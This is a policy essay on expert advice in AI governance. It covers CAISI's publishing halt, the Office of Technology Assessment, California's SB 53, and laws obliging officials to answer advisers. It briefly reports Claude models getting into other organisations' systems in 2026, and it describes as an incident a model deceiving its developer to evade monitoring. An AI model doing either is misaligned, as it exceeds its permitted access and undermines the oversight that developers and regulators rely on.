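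Critics mostly objected to how the government had acted. Kessler confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review, so experts at the Defense, State and Energy departments had no formal chance to comment. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, called the approach "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", as quoted in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. Just Security argued that without broader safety rules the department might have no option but one-off private directives. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a process would give a testing body's findings a definite place in the decision, which they lacked in June.

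The voluntary framework that the June order called for might have settled some of this. The White House said on August 3 that the framework was final, but did not release the document or disclose the measures it uses or the date when companies would start following it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still secret in September.

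### The halt to publishing

In early June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios on June 26, asking them to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He argued that its reports helped outside researchers and had shown American businesses the security flaws in Chinese models. Members of Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press still described the center as no longer publishing its research.

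The center continued some of its work during the halt. Its news page at NIST lists assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, one released in mid-June and the other in August. The page also lists draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things, with comments open until February 2027. By late August, the center had also published a preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3's hacking abilities, written with the British institute, according to the Wilson Center.

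The page lists no report from those months on a leading American model. Z.ai had published the weights of both its models, so the center could test them without permission, and the administration was happy to publicize the faults of Chinese AI. American developers' models matter more for safety because they are generally the most capable, but the public now hears the least about them.

Some secrecy is sensible, because a report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards is useful to criminals until the developer has fixed the problem. But the center could say that it had tested a model, how serious the flaws were and whether the developer had fixed them, without explaining how to exploit them. When it says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it found serious flaws, found none or never tested the model.

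Unpublished findings can still affect what the government buys. The center has agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, evaluate AI before agencies use it. If the GSA rejected a model because of a test, that would be the kind of documented government decision that is missing so far.

### Independence from the White House

The plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House became public in October. Reuters reported that a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that staff at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

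The June dispute is the best argument for the move. Lutnick signed the letter, Bessent took Amazon's call, and Trump approved the restriction, all within a day, though none of them could judge a jailbreak. A tester might have told them that afternoon what Anthropic said later, that much weaker models could do the same thing, or might have explained why the jailbreak was alarming anyway. Supporters also think being near the president could make the center more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

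Critics worry that political staff will change or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. The publishing halt makes this worry more credible. Cairncross helped impose it and was one of the two officials the three were supposed to report to, though he left the government in November.

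Companies also have reason to care whether a government tester is impartial. The administration had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to agree that the Pentagon could use its models for any lawful purpose. Executives from other developers sat on the president's advisory council. A company in Anthropic's position might wonder whether a tester who answers to the White House would treat it the same as its rivals, and it can withdraw from testing if it decides the tester would not.

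The center may have had less independence to lose than the critics think. No law protected it at the Commerce Department, where one director lasted four days, and its publishing stopped months before the planned move. The British institute has more money, more staff and steadier backing, but it also answers to ministers, who could probably suppress a report.

On balance the center needs better access to decisions. The White House could provide it by inviting the testers to meetings while leaving them free to tell developers what they find and to publish once the flaws are fixed. The administration has so far brought the testers closer to decisions without restoring that freedom. If the center published a critical report on a model from one of the companies closest to Trump, that would be good evidence that the administration had changed its mind.

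## Expert advice to legislatures

Anthropic wanted the law to set out a process for blocking unsafe releases, and only a legislature can write such a law. Legislatures also decide whether to fund a testing center. Yet few legislators know much about AI, and the aides who advise them cover many other subjects. Experts have tried to supply that expertise through a permanent office, a temporary commission, a panel of academics, and specialists on loan.

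### The Office of Technology Assessment

In a 1972 debate, Representative Charles Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. That October, Congress created its own Office of Technology Assessment to study the effects of new technologies.

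A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the office. A committee chair could request a study, alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board could also start a study, and the director could do so after consulting the board. In its last decade the office had at most 143 employees, plus many contractors. It produced about 750 reports and papers in all, and its budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995.

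For a full assessment, the staff defined the question, hired contractors, consulted a panel of outside experts and interested groups, and sent the draft out for review. The published report gave the case for and against several policy options and left the choice to Congress. This could take 18 months or more. At that pace, a study begun when ChatGPT came out would have appeared in mid-2024, after Biden's AI order and most of its deadlines.

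In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, the political scientist Bruce Bimber argues that the Office of Technology Assessment was neutral because of whom it served. A president's adviser serves one person and benefits from sharing that person's aims. The office served hundreds of members of Congress who disagreed with each other and voted on its budget, so it was safest when it favored neither party.

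The office took some years to learn this. Critics at first accused it of working for Senator Ted Kennedy, and its second director lasted less than a year. The next director, John Gibbons, who later became Bill Clinton's science adviser, kept it from taking firm positions. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) reports that by 1991 a joint project of two think tanks, one conservative and one closer to the Democrats, found that members of both parties considered the office highly credible.

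The Office of Technology Assessment's 1983 study of lie detectors probably influenced federal law. It found little scientific support for using them to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from doing so. Unions and civil liberties groups were also campaigning for the law, so the study was not the only influence.

Since the office closed, committees that had relied on it have not attracted the same level of experts from research organisations to testify, according to research summarised in Mclaren's *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?* The office may have helped committees work out whom to invite.

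The office left the choice to Congress, but critics still attacked it when its technical findings were unwelcome. In the 1980s it doubted that Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield would work. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the office of bias, and Senator Jesse Helms called its work on the subject "pernicious and distorted."

### Why Congress stopped paying for it

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 on a promise of smaller government, and they started by cutting Congress itself. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the Office of Technology Assessment's budget, praised the office's "good, solid professionals" but argued that GAO and the Congressional Research Service could do the same work. Two other Republicans, Amo Houghton and Henry Hyde, tried to save the office by moving it into the research service and cutting its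 budget from $22 million to $15 million, but they failed and it closed.

The Harvard Ash Center's *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024) calls the saving from closing the Office of Technology Assessment largely symbolic. Republicans' suspicion that the office leaned towards the Democrats, who had run the House for 40 years, probably mattered too, though many agencies survive despite having critics. Bimber, as quoted by Cato Unbound, pointed out that the office had a less formal role in making policy than its sister agencies. Members need the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimates to follow their own budget rules, for example, but no bill had to wait for a technology assessment. The office's neutrality had made it acceptable to both parties but had not given either much reason to defend it.

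Congress never repealed the 1972 law. It still provides for a director and a board with the power to subpoena witnesses, but nobody holds the posts because Congress appropriates no money for them.

GAO has partly replaced the office. It began with a pilot study in 2002 and had published 16 technology assessments by April 2020, or fewer than one a year. In 2019 it set up a larger science team, which it planned to grow from 49 people to as many as 140. That year the House also approved $6 million to revive the old office, but the final budget left the money out.

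More reports would only partly solve the problem, because someone in Congress has to use them. A 2019 study by the National Academy of Public Administration found that committee staff numbers fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015. The Academy recommended a new office, led by a congressional science adviser, to help committees hire experts and make better use of the advice they already get.

### The National Security Commission on AI

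The defence act that Donald Trump signed in August 2018 created a temporary commission to review AI and recommend next steps to Congress and the administration (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Defense Authorization Act Creates New "Commission on AI"*, 2018). Members of Congress chose 12 of its 15 commissioners and the administration chose the other three. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, chaired it, and executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle also served.

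The commission sent Congress its advice in batches. At one meeting in 2020 it unanimously approved 35 recommendations, months before its final report was due, according to Defense Daily's *National Security Commission Approves Latest AI Recommendations*. Committees could then use those recommendations in the next defence bill. The final report of March 2021 ran to more than 700 pages and included draft legislation and draft executive orders.

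Draft text saves committee staff a lot of work. If a commission only recommends better testing of military AI, an aide still has to decide which official should do it, which law to amend and how much money to authorise, and may never find time to do this. A finished clause can go straight into the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. Kraus (2026) observed in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT's release has been in that bill. The December 2025 act was 1,259 pages long, so a technical clause that the committee's leaders support may not attract much opposition.

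The commission also had to finish its work by October 2021, and its staff would not be available after that to explain what they had meant.

Several of the commission's ideas quickly became law. The defence act for fiscal 2021 put the Pentagon's joint AI center under the deputy defence secretary and authorised a senior steering committee on emerging technology, both close to what the commission had proposed. Counting enacted recommendations would be a poor way to measure its influence, though, because some called for a committee and others for billions of dollars. The people who would write the bills had also chosen most of the commission's members, and some of the ideas were already circulating in Congress.

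The commission's expensive recommendations were less successful. It wanted the government to double its spending on non-defence AI research each year, reaching $32 billion in 2026. In May 2024 a group of four senators led by Chuck Schumer endorsed that figure and credited the commission, but their policy "roadmap" did not appropriate any money.

Most of the report was about competing with China through chips, research and recruitment. The parts most relevant to severe risks concerned testing military AI, better standards and tools for measuring whether AI is reliable, and a public statement that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of that decision. Human control was already American policy and many others had urged such an agreement, so the agreement is weak evidence of the commission's influence.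 Very little in the report would have made a commercial developer test a model before releasing it.

### California's working group and SB 53

California came closer to regulating developers directly in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The bill would have required developers to hire outside auditors, hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and be able to shut a model down completely. A new state board would have updated the rules.

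Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill regulated models according to their size and cost instead of where people used them, and wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley to advise him.

The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and finished in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill, but it argued for a "trust but verify" policy, in which companies disclose what they know about their models and outsiders check it. One of its arguments drew on the history of the tobacco and oil industries, which knew their products were harmful long before the public did.

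Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, before the legislature. He expanded it in July to incorporate the report's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

| What the report favoured | What SB 53 does | Was it in SB 1047? |
|---|---|---|
| Public information on safety, security and testing before release | Large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Yes, as redacted safety protocols |
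| Oversight of models used inside the company | Large developers send the state confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | Partly |
| Protection for whistleblowers, perhaps even when no law has been broken | Protects employees who work on safety risks and report a serious danger | Yes |
| Incident reports, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may report too | Developers only |
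| Independent assessment, and legal protection for outside researchers | Developers say how far they used outside assessors | Audits, yes |
| Thresholds that don't rely on computing power alone and are easy to change | 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million; a state department suggests changes each year | Computing power and cost, which a board could update |
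| Information on training data and on how people use models | Nothing | No |

The last column shows that Wiener had proposed most of these duties before the working group existed, which makes the group look less original. Its main effect was probably on Newsom, who had said he would accept rules grounded in science and would have found it awkward to veto a bill that cited the scientists he had chosen. The law's opening findings, reproduced in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, state that the group "recommended sound principles", and few White House advisers have had so clear a link between their advice and a statute.

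The group's leaders were careful not to claim too much, saying that the law "moves us towards" their principles (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

### What else shaped the bill

Lobbying explains much of the gap between the report and the law. Three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic supported it. Several technology and business associations opposed it or demanded changes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators that September, lists what came out of the bill "to address opposition concerns":

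- independent audits from 2030;
- nine-tenths of the maximum fine, which fell from $10 million to $1 million;
- whistleblower protection for contractors;
- most duties for developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million;
- the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers.

The last of these cuts replaced an official's power with advice. The California Department of Technology will recommend new definitions each year from 2027, but the legislature can ignore them. Bommasani and colleagues had stressed that thresholds must be easy to update.

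The experts had also warned against ordinary measures of company size, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and possibly dangerous models. The $500 million threshold goes against that advice, but it spares start-ups a lot of paperwork, which the report accepted as a legitimate aim. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must still report incidents.

The definition of an incident may be a bigger weakness. Under SB 53, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The 2026 cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems would probably not have qualified on that ground. However, a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring can count even if no one is hurt. The report had recommended starting with a narrow definition, to avoid overwhelming officials with trivial reports, and widening it later.

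Companies were already doing much of what SB 53 requires. Sen. Scott Wiener's office described the law as turning their voluntary commitments into legal requirements. A large developer must now follow the safety framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't. But the company still writes the framework, and the law sets no standard for how safe a model must be. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) called the law foundational but limited.

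Even so, SB 53 is more durable than most of what advice to Washington has produced. It put the threshold of 10^26 operations into state law months after Trump revoked the federal order that had made the threshold well known, and a new governor could not remove it alone.

The largest piece missing from SB 53 was outside assessment. California partly restored it a year later, on September 9, 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary system of independent organisations to assess AI models. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that the law enacts one of the panel's main recommendations. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a state register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting audits needed to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI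 auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing.

Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. But the companies that signed Trump's accord three weeks later promised outside audits, and California will at least be able to check whether the auditors are competent and independent.

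### Technical fellows in Congress

Members of Congress can also host an expert in their office for free through fellowship programmes. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973. TechCongress has placed technologists there since 2016, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service more recently began placing specialists in AI and biotechnology.

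The programme picks the fellows, trains them in how Congress works and introduces them to offices. Fellows and offices then interview each other and agree on a placement, usually for about a year. The fellow works much like any other aide, but the programme or a partner pays them with money from foundations, scientific societies, companies or other donors.

A fellow might explain a technical report to a senator, write questions for a hearing, or notice that a bill's definition of AI would cover a spreadsheet. Fellows can draft amendments and negotiate the wording with other offices. They can't vote, and a member can ignore them, but few colleagues may be able to check their technical work. That gives fellows some of what Aghion and Tirole call "real authority" over details.

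The funding of these advisers became a public dispute in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for Horizon fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are Open Philanthropy's main funders. Critics said the arrangement let a rich donor shift Washington's attention from harms such as bias to the risk of AI catastrophes. They also pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to leading AI companies, which might gain from rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

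Technology companies were funding fellows too. That December Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for six AI fellows through AAAS. Two worked for Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, both members of Schumer's group on AI.

The programmes reply that donors don't choose the fellows or where they work, and that fellows answer to their host offices. House ethics rules also bar an office from giving a fellow duties that would benefit the sponsor. These safeguards should prevent a donor from dictating an amendment, but they do less to limit a donor's influence over which kinds of experts are available. A donor who pays for experts with particular concerns can change what Congress hears without instructing anyone.

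An office without a fellow can still get biased advice, because it may have to rely on lobbyists, whose job is to persuade it. Congress could remove most of the risk of bias from fellows' funders by paying for the posts itself. Until it does, publishing each fellow's funder and host office would help other members account for possible bias, and having several funders would be safer than having one.

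Evidence that fellows change policy is mostly anecdotal. Programmes can point to former fellows who stayed on as staff and to bills they worked on, but an office that wants an AI fellow probably cared about AI already. A fairer test would compare offices that got a fellow with similar offices that asked for one but did not get one, and look for differences in the laws they helped to pass.

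## Laws that oblige officials to answer advice

A senator can ignore a fellow's advice without telling anyone, and a president can do the same with the science adviser's. Some laws create a duty to respond, under which the official still makes the decision but must accept or reject the advice publicly, with reasons, by a deadline.

Officials can still legally reject the advice, so the duty to answer works mostly by making rejection unpleasant. Journalists and the people at risk learn what the experts recommended and which official rejected it. Legislators can question that official or put the advice in a bill. A court may order an official who misses the deadline to answer, though judges seldom question technical reasons. Someone also has to write a reason for the rejection that will still look sensible after an accident, and accepting the advice is sometimes easier.

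### The nuclear weapons safety board

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to advise the energy secretary on safety at the plants that make and maintain nuclear weapons. The board cannot regulate the Energy Department or fine it. But Congress designed its procedure so that officials could not easily dismiss its advice, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). The steps are in the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023):

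1. The board sends the secretary a draft with its evidence, and the secretary has 30 days to comment.
2. The board sends the final version and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
3. The secretary has 45 days from publication to accept or reject each part and publish the answer. The board can allow another 45.
4. If the secretary rejects anything, the board must reaffirm or revise its advice. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasons and send them to six congressional committees.
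5. The department has 90 days to write a plan for whatever the secretary accepted, and a year to carry it out or explain the delay to the committees.

A secretary who finds that a recommendation would cost too much or delay required weapons work must report this to the president and the same committees. If the board sees an imminent or severe threat to public safety, it skips the first four steps and the president decides.

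The Department of Energy's *Board Recommendations* lists 63 recommendations since 1990, of which 60 (95%) are closed. The board can close a recommendation before the department has completed all its commitments. Fletcher reported that the board closed one on stabilising nuclear materials when the department had completed 47 of 50.

One success was at the Pantex Plant in Texas, the only place where the United States can assemble nuclear weapons. In 2019 the board warned that the plant had not adequately controlled some hazards in its work on nuclear explosives. The department accepted the advice, carried out a plan and reviewed whether the plan had worked. The board closed the recommendation in January 2025, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

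The board's next recommendation, also in 2019, was about the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which handles tritium, a radioactive gas used in warheads. The department's own calculations showed that some accidents could expose workers to more than 6,000 rem of radiation. Without treatment, a dose of about 500 rem kills half the people who receive it.

The department rejected the whole recommendation, and the campaign group SRS Watch said this had never happened before (*In Troubling Move, DOE for First Time Rejects Safety Board Recommendation*, 2019). The department argued that its existing work and a planned new building already dealt with the problem, so doing more would duplicate them (National Nuclear Security Administration, *Notice of Availability*, 2020). The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2019) replied that the department had not committed to some of this work and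 that the building was more than a decade away. It added that by promising improvements without accepting the recommendation, the department avoided a formal plan that outsiders could check.

The secretary's final refusal came in January 2020, 206 days after the recommendation. In 2023 the board asked for yearly reports on the improvements, and the department missed the one due in April 2026.

The Energy Department also rejected eight of the 11 parts of a 2020 recommendation on its nuclear safety rules, according to Exchange Monitor's *Energy Dept. Changes to Main Nuke Safety Management Reg*. But the procedure extended the dispute into the next administration, which made the final decision in October 2021. By autumn 2024, the department had reached 11 of the 17 milestones in its plan for that recommendation.

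### How the board lost its power to advise

The board should have five members and needs three for a quorum. Since October 2025 it has had one, Patricia Lee, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). A single member cannot issue recommendations or hold hearings, as GAO had warned shortly before. The board made its last recommendation in January 2024, so the energy secretary, who must answer its recommendations, has received no new ones since.

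The department has also become less willing to share information. In fiscal 2025 it gave the board more than 3,000 documents. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress in July that, in the first half of 2026, the department explicitly denied eight requests for access and met none of its outstanding commitments on open recommendations. Some officials said they had not answered certain requests because the board lacked a quorum, according to an April letter from the board. Lee replied that the law does not make their cooperation conditional on a quorum.

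The board has also suspended many of its regular public reports, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. In November, the Arms Control Association blamed the White House for not nominating enough members in *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026). Congress added to the shortage by barring most members from staying on after their terms end. A president who dislikes a duty to respond can therefore avoid it without changing the law, by not appointing advisers.

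### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and sends recommendations to anyone who could prevent similar ones, including federal agencies, states, airlines and manufacturers. The U.S. Code's *Secretary of Transportation’s responses to safety recommendations* requires only the transportation secretary to reply formally to each recommendation, within 90 days. The secretary can adopt all of a recommendation, adopt part of it or refuse it, but must explain any refusal. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations.

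The secretary must also report to Congress each year on unfinished and refused recommendations, with reasons for refusals and missed deadlines, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 49, §1135*. The NTSB then has 90 days to send Congress its comments on that report, according to FindLaw's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*. The NTSB also grades each reply, and one of the grades in the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration's *Aviation Recommendations* is "Open Unacceptable Response". This makes it harder for an agency to present a polite reply as progress.

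The NTSB issued 131 recommendations in 2025, 14 of them urgent, according to its *2025 Annual Report to Congress*. The agency has long said that recipients eventually adopt more than 80% of its recommendations. Many of those recipients have no legal duty to answer, so the NTSB's reputation and the publicity around accidents probably explain much of this adoption rate.

In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB's investigation led to both a quick success and a long failure. In March the NTSB urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to keep helicopters off part of a route while planes were using certain runways, and the FAA restricted the route within days. The FAA had no deadline requiring it to act that fast, but officials would have found it very hard to defend waiting.

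The failure concerns ADS-B In, a system that lets pilots see the positions nearby aircraft broadcast. The NTSB had been asking for wider use of it for well over a decade before the crash. In January 2026 the board finished its investigation and made 50 recommendations. Six months later its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the country was "no closer today" to fixing many of the safety gaps, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026).

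The NTSB has taken the argument to Congress. It published a comparison of two bills, finding that one would require ADS-B In everywhere the board wanted it and the other in none of those places. A member who votes for the weaker bill can't claim that it does what the board asked.

### Britain's Climate Change Committee

Under Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, an expert committee recommends "carbon budgets", which are legal limits on the country's greenhouse gas emissions over five years. Ministers must consider its advice before they set a budget, and must publish their reasons if they choose a different level. The committee also reports to Parliament on progress by the end of June each year, and the government must reply by October 15.

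Labour and Conservative-led governments set the first six carbon budgets, which mostly bind future ministers, at the level the committee recommended. They were much slower to adopt the policies needed to meet those budgets, such as policies on home heating or flights, which annoy voters immediately. In its 2019 progress report, the committee said the government had fully delivered only one of the 25 main actions it had asked for a year earlier, and had made no progress on ten.

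The committee's best-known success came in 2019, when it advised Britain to cut its net emissions to zero by 2050. Parliament wrote the target into law within two months. But ministers had asked for the advice, and climate protests that spring had made it politically difficult to refuse. The committee has also advised against a net increase in airport capacity since 2020, but in January 2025 the government backed a third runway at Heathrow.

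Courts have put more pressure on British ministers than on American ones. In 2022 and 2024, the High Court found the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets unlawful. The judges were enforcing ministers' duty to have adequate plans, not their duty to answer the Climate Change Committee. The committee's advice had the most force once Parliament had made it a binding target for ministers.

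### How often the drug regulator agrees with its committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on some drugs before it decides whether to approve them. After the vote, the responsible official has 90 days to tell the people affected, mainly the manufacturer, what the decision is or why there isn't one yet.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions matched 88% of the 298 votes the paper compares. The agency approved 97% of the new drugs that committees favoured but rejected only 67% of those they opposed.

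An earlier study by Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) covered 2008 to 2015 and included medical devices. It found that the FDA disagreed with its committees 22% of the time and was the stricter side in three-quarters of those cases. The two studies seem to reach opposite conclusions, probably because Daval and colleagues allowed more time for approval. Their study counts a recommendation to approve a drug as followed even if the FDA first turned the drug down and approved it years later.

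The clearest recent case of an agency refusing its advisers' advice involved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020, no member of the FDA's advisory committee accepted the drug's one successful trial as the main evidence that it worked. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 on different grounds, and three committee members resigned.

| Adviser | Who must answer | Deadline | Record |
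|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons safety board | Energy secretary | 45 days, or 90 with an extension | 60 of 63 recommendations closed |
| NTSB | Transportation secretary | 90 days | More than 80% adopted, by its own account, including by recipients with no duty to answer |
| Climate Change Committee | UK government | October 15 each year | First six carbon budgets accepted; 1 of 25 policy actions delivered in a year |
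| FDA drug committees | FDA official in charge | 90 days | Agency matched 88% of 298 votes |

### Why agreement overstates influence

Suppose two advisers have the same ten ideas. The minister already plans to carry out four of them, could be persuaded of two more and would refuse the other four. The bolder adviser recommends all ten, gets a 60% acceptance rate and changes two decisions. The more cautious one recommends the four already planned and one of the two persuadable ones, and gets a 100% acceptance rate but changes only one decision.

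An adviser who cares about the acceptance rate, or about good relations with the minister, will learn to be cautious. The acceptance rate then rises while the adviser's influence falls. Aghion and Tirole saw the same problem with counting how often a boss overrules a subordinate.

The FDA also influences its advisory committees. It chooses which drugs to send them, writes the questions and gives members its staff's analysis before they vote. This should make the agency and its committees agree more often, although the FDA also tends to consult them on hard cases, which should make agreement less common.

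A better measure would compare what the decision maker planned before hearing the advice with what happened afterwards. The nuclear board's procedure could supply some of this evidence, because the secretary comments on the board's draft before the board writes the final version. If the secretary's comments were always public, researchers could see what each side gave up.

### Duties that already cover AI advice

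No US law obliges anyone to answer a finding by CAISSI, but two general laws apply to other advice on AI. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, when a presidential advisory committee gives the president a public report, the president or a delegate must tell Congress within a year what they propose to do about its recommendations, or why they will do nothing. PCAST is such a committee, so the law should apply to its report on AI's risks if that report is public. But AI can change a lot in a year, and the council gets no formal chance to reply.

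The other law requires agency heads to tell Congress in writing, within 180 days of a GAO recommendation, what they have done about it. The law covered GAO's AI recommendations of December 2023, but agencies carried out few of them, and hardly anyone was pressing them to do more.

The European Union's AI Act lets a panel of independent scientists send the European Commission a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model that may pose a concrete risk across the EU. The scientists must give reasons for the alert, and the Commission "may" then use its powers to investigate. The Act does not require the Commission to give public reasons if it ignores the alert.

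No law required anyone to respond to the Cyber Safety Review Board, which Joe Biden created in 2021 partly on the model of the NTSB. Even so, in 2024, after a board report criticised Microsoft's security, the company's president told Congress that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every problem in the report. But no statute protected the board, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

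### What a duty for frontier AI would need

The duty to respond should cover only formal written recommendations, so that officials don't have to answer every test result. CAISI might issue one when a model exceeds a set level of dangerous capability, or when the center's testers get around important safeguards. The center should decide when to issue one, because a secretary who controlled that decision could avoid the duty. The nuclear board's trouble also suggests letting an acting director issue recommendations and giving the center a legal right to the information it needs.

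It makes sense to send the advice to both the developer, which can fix a safeguard, and the commerce secretary, who can use whatever legal powers the government has. CAISI is part of the secretary's department, so the law would have to let it send its advice to Congress at the same time. Otherwise the secretary could ask for a milder draft.

The **deadline** would have to be far shorter than in the older laws. Even without extensions, the nuclear procedure allows 105 days for comments, an answer and a final decision, plus the time the board takes to reaffirm its recommendation. That is more than three times the early-access period in Trump's June 2026 order. An answer within seven days might be realistic, with 48 hours for the most serious findings. These deadlines would suit a recommendation to delay a release or fix a flaw better than one that needs a new regulation.

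A law can require officials to answer **secret findings** as well as public ones. The nuclear law exempts classified information from publication but still requires an answer. Under an AI law, a few congressional committees could receive the full finding, while the public would see only its date, its severity and whether the recipient accepted it. For commercial secrets and unpatched flaws, the center could publish the details once the developer had fixed the problem, or after 90 days. The law would need to require publication, because officials have already told the center to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

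If the recipient refuses the advice, CAISSI should reaffirm or revise it, and the recipient should then make a final decision and give reasons. If the recipient misses the deadline, CAISSI should notify Congress, as the NTSB does when certain reports do not arrive. The developer could still release the model, but its lawyers would know that the warning and the company's answer might both be evidence in a later lawsuit.

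The duty would restrain the government as well as the companies. Howard Lutnick restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, and the public never learned what CAISI had thought of Amazon's report beforehand. Under a duty to respond, the center could have recommended the next day that he lift the control, and Lutnick would have had to explain within a week why he was keeping it.

### Delay, box-ticking and cautious advice

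An official who must answer within 90 days may wait 90 days before doing anything. To avoid this, the nuclear law lets the secretary act before the plan is ready, and the FAA restricted the helicopter route within days. But some delay is unavoidable, because officials need time to write a reason they can defend. When an AI model is about to be released, the law should let the government act first and explain afterwards.

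Box-ticking is harder to prevent, because a minister can accept a recommendation "in principle", announce a review and do nothing else. Public grades and plans with dated milestones help, although the Energy Department accepted part of the 2020 recommendation, wrote such a plan and then stopped carrying it out. Writing replies also takes up skilled people's time, and at a center as small as CAISSI, arguing over the wording takes staff away from testing the next model.

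The most serious objection is that the duty might make the advice more timid. A public refusal embarrasses the adviser too, and a board whose advice is often rejected may start to look irrelevant. The nuclear board made 31 recommendations from 1990 to 1994, 10 from 2005 to 2012, and 6 since 2013, when Congress gave the secretary the right to comment on drafts. The decline may reflect growing caution, but it could have other causes. The board may have addressed the worst problems first, it also raises concerns by letter, and reviewers in 2018 found its members badly divided.

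An adviser could more safely recommend something unpopular with a fixed term and protection from dismissal except for misconduct. Congress could also ask the adviser each year to list the problems on which they considered making a recommendation but did not, and explain why. Some of the list would have to be secret, but it would be the best available record of the advice the adviser expected officials to refuse.

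## Budget review, sign-off and other shared powers

Some arrangements go beyond a duty to respond and give the adviser a share in the decision, through a say over budgets, a sign-off that agencies need or a vote. The strongest give the adviser money and staff to act alone. Most of the evidence comes from other fields, such as drug control and cybersecurity, because AI advisers have rarely held these powers.

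### The annual priorities memo

OSTP and OMB send agencies a joint memo each year on the research the administration wants to fund. In the memo *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, Kratsios and OMB director Russell Vought (2026) set nine priorities for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. Agencies only have to "consider" the priorities, "as appropriate", when they prepare their budget requests.

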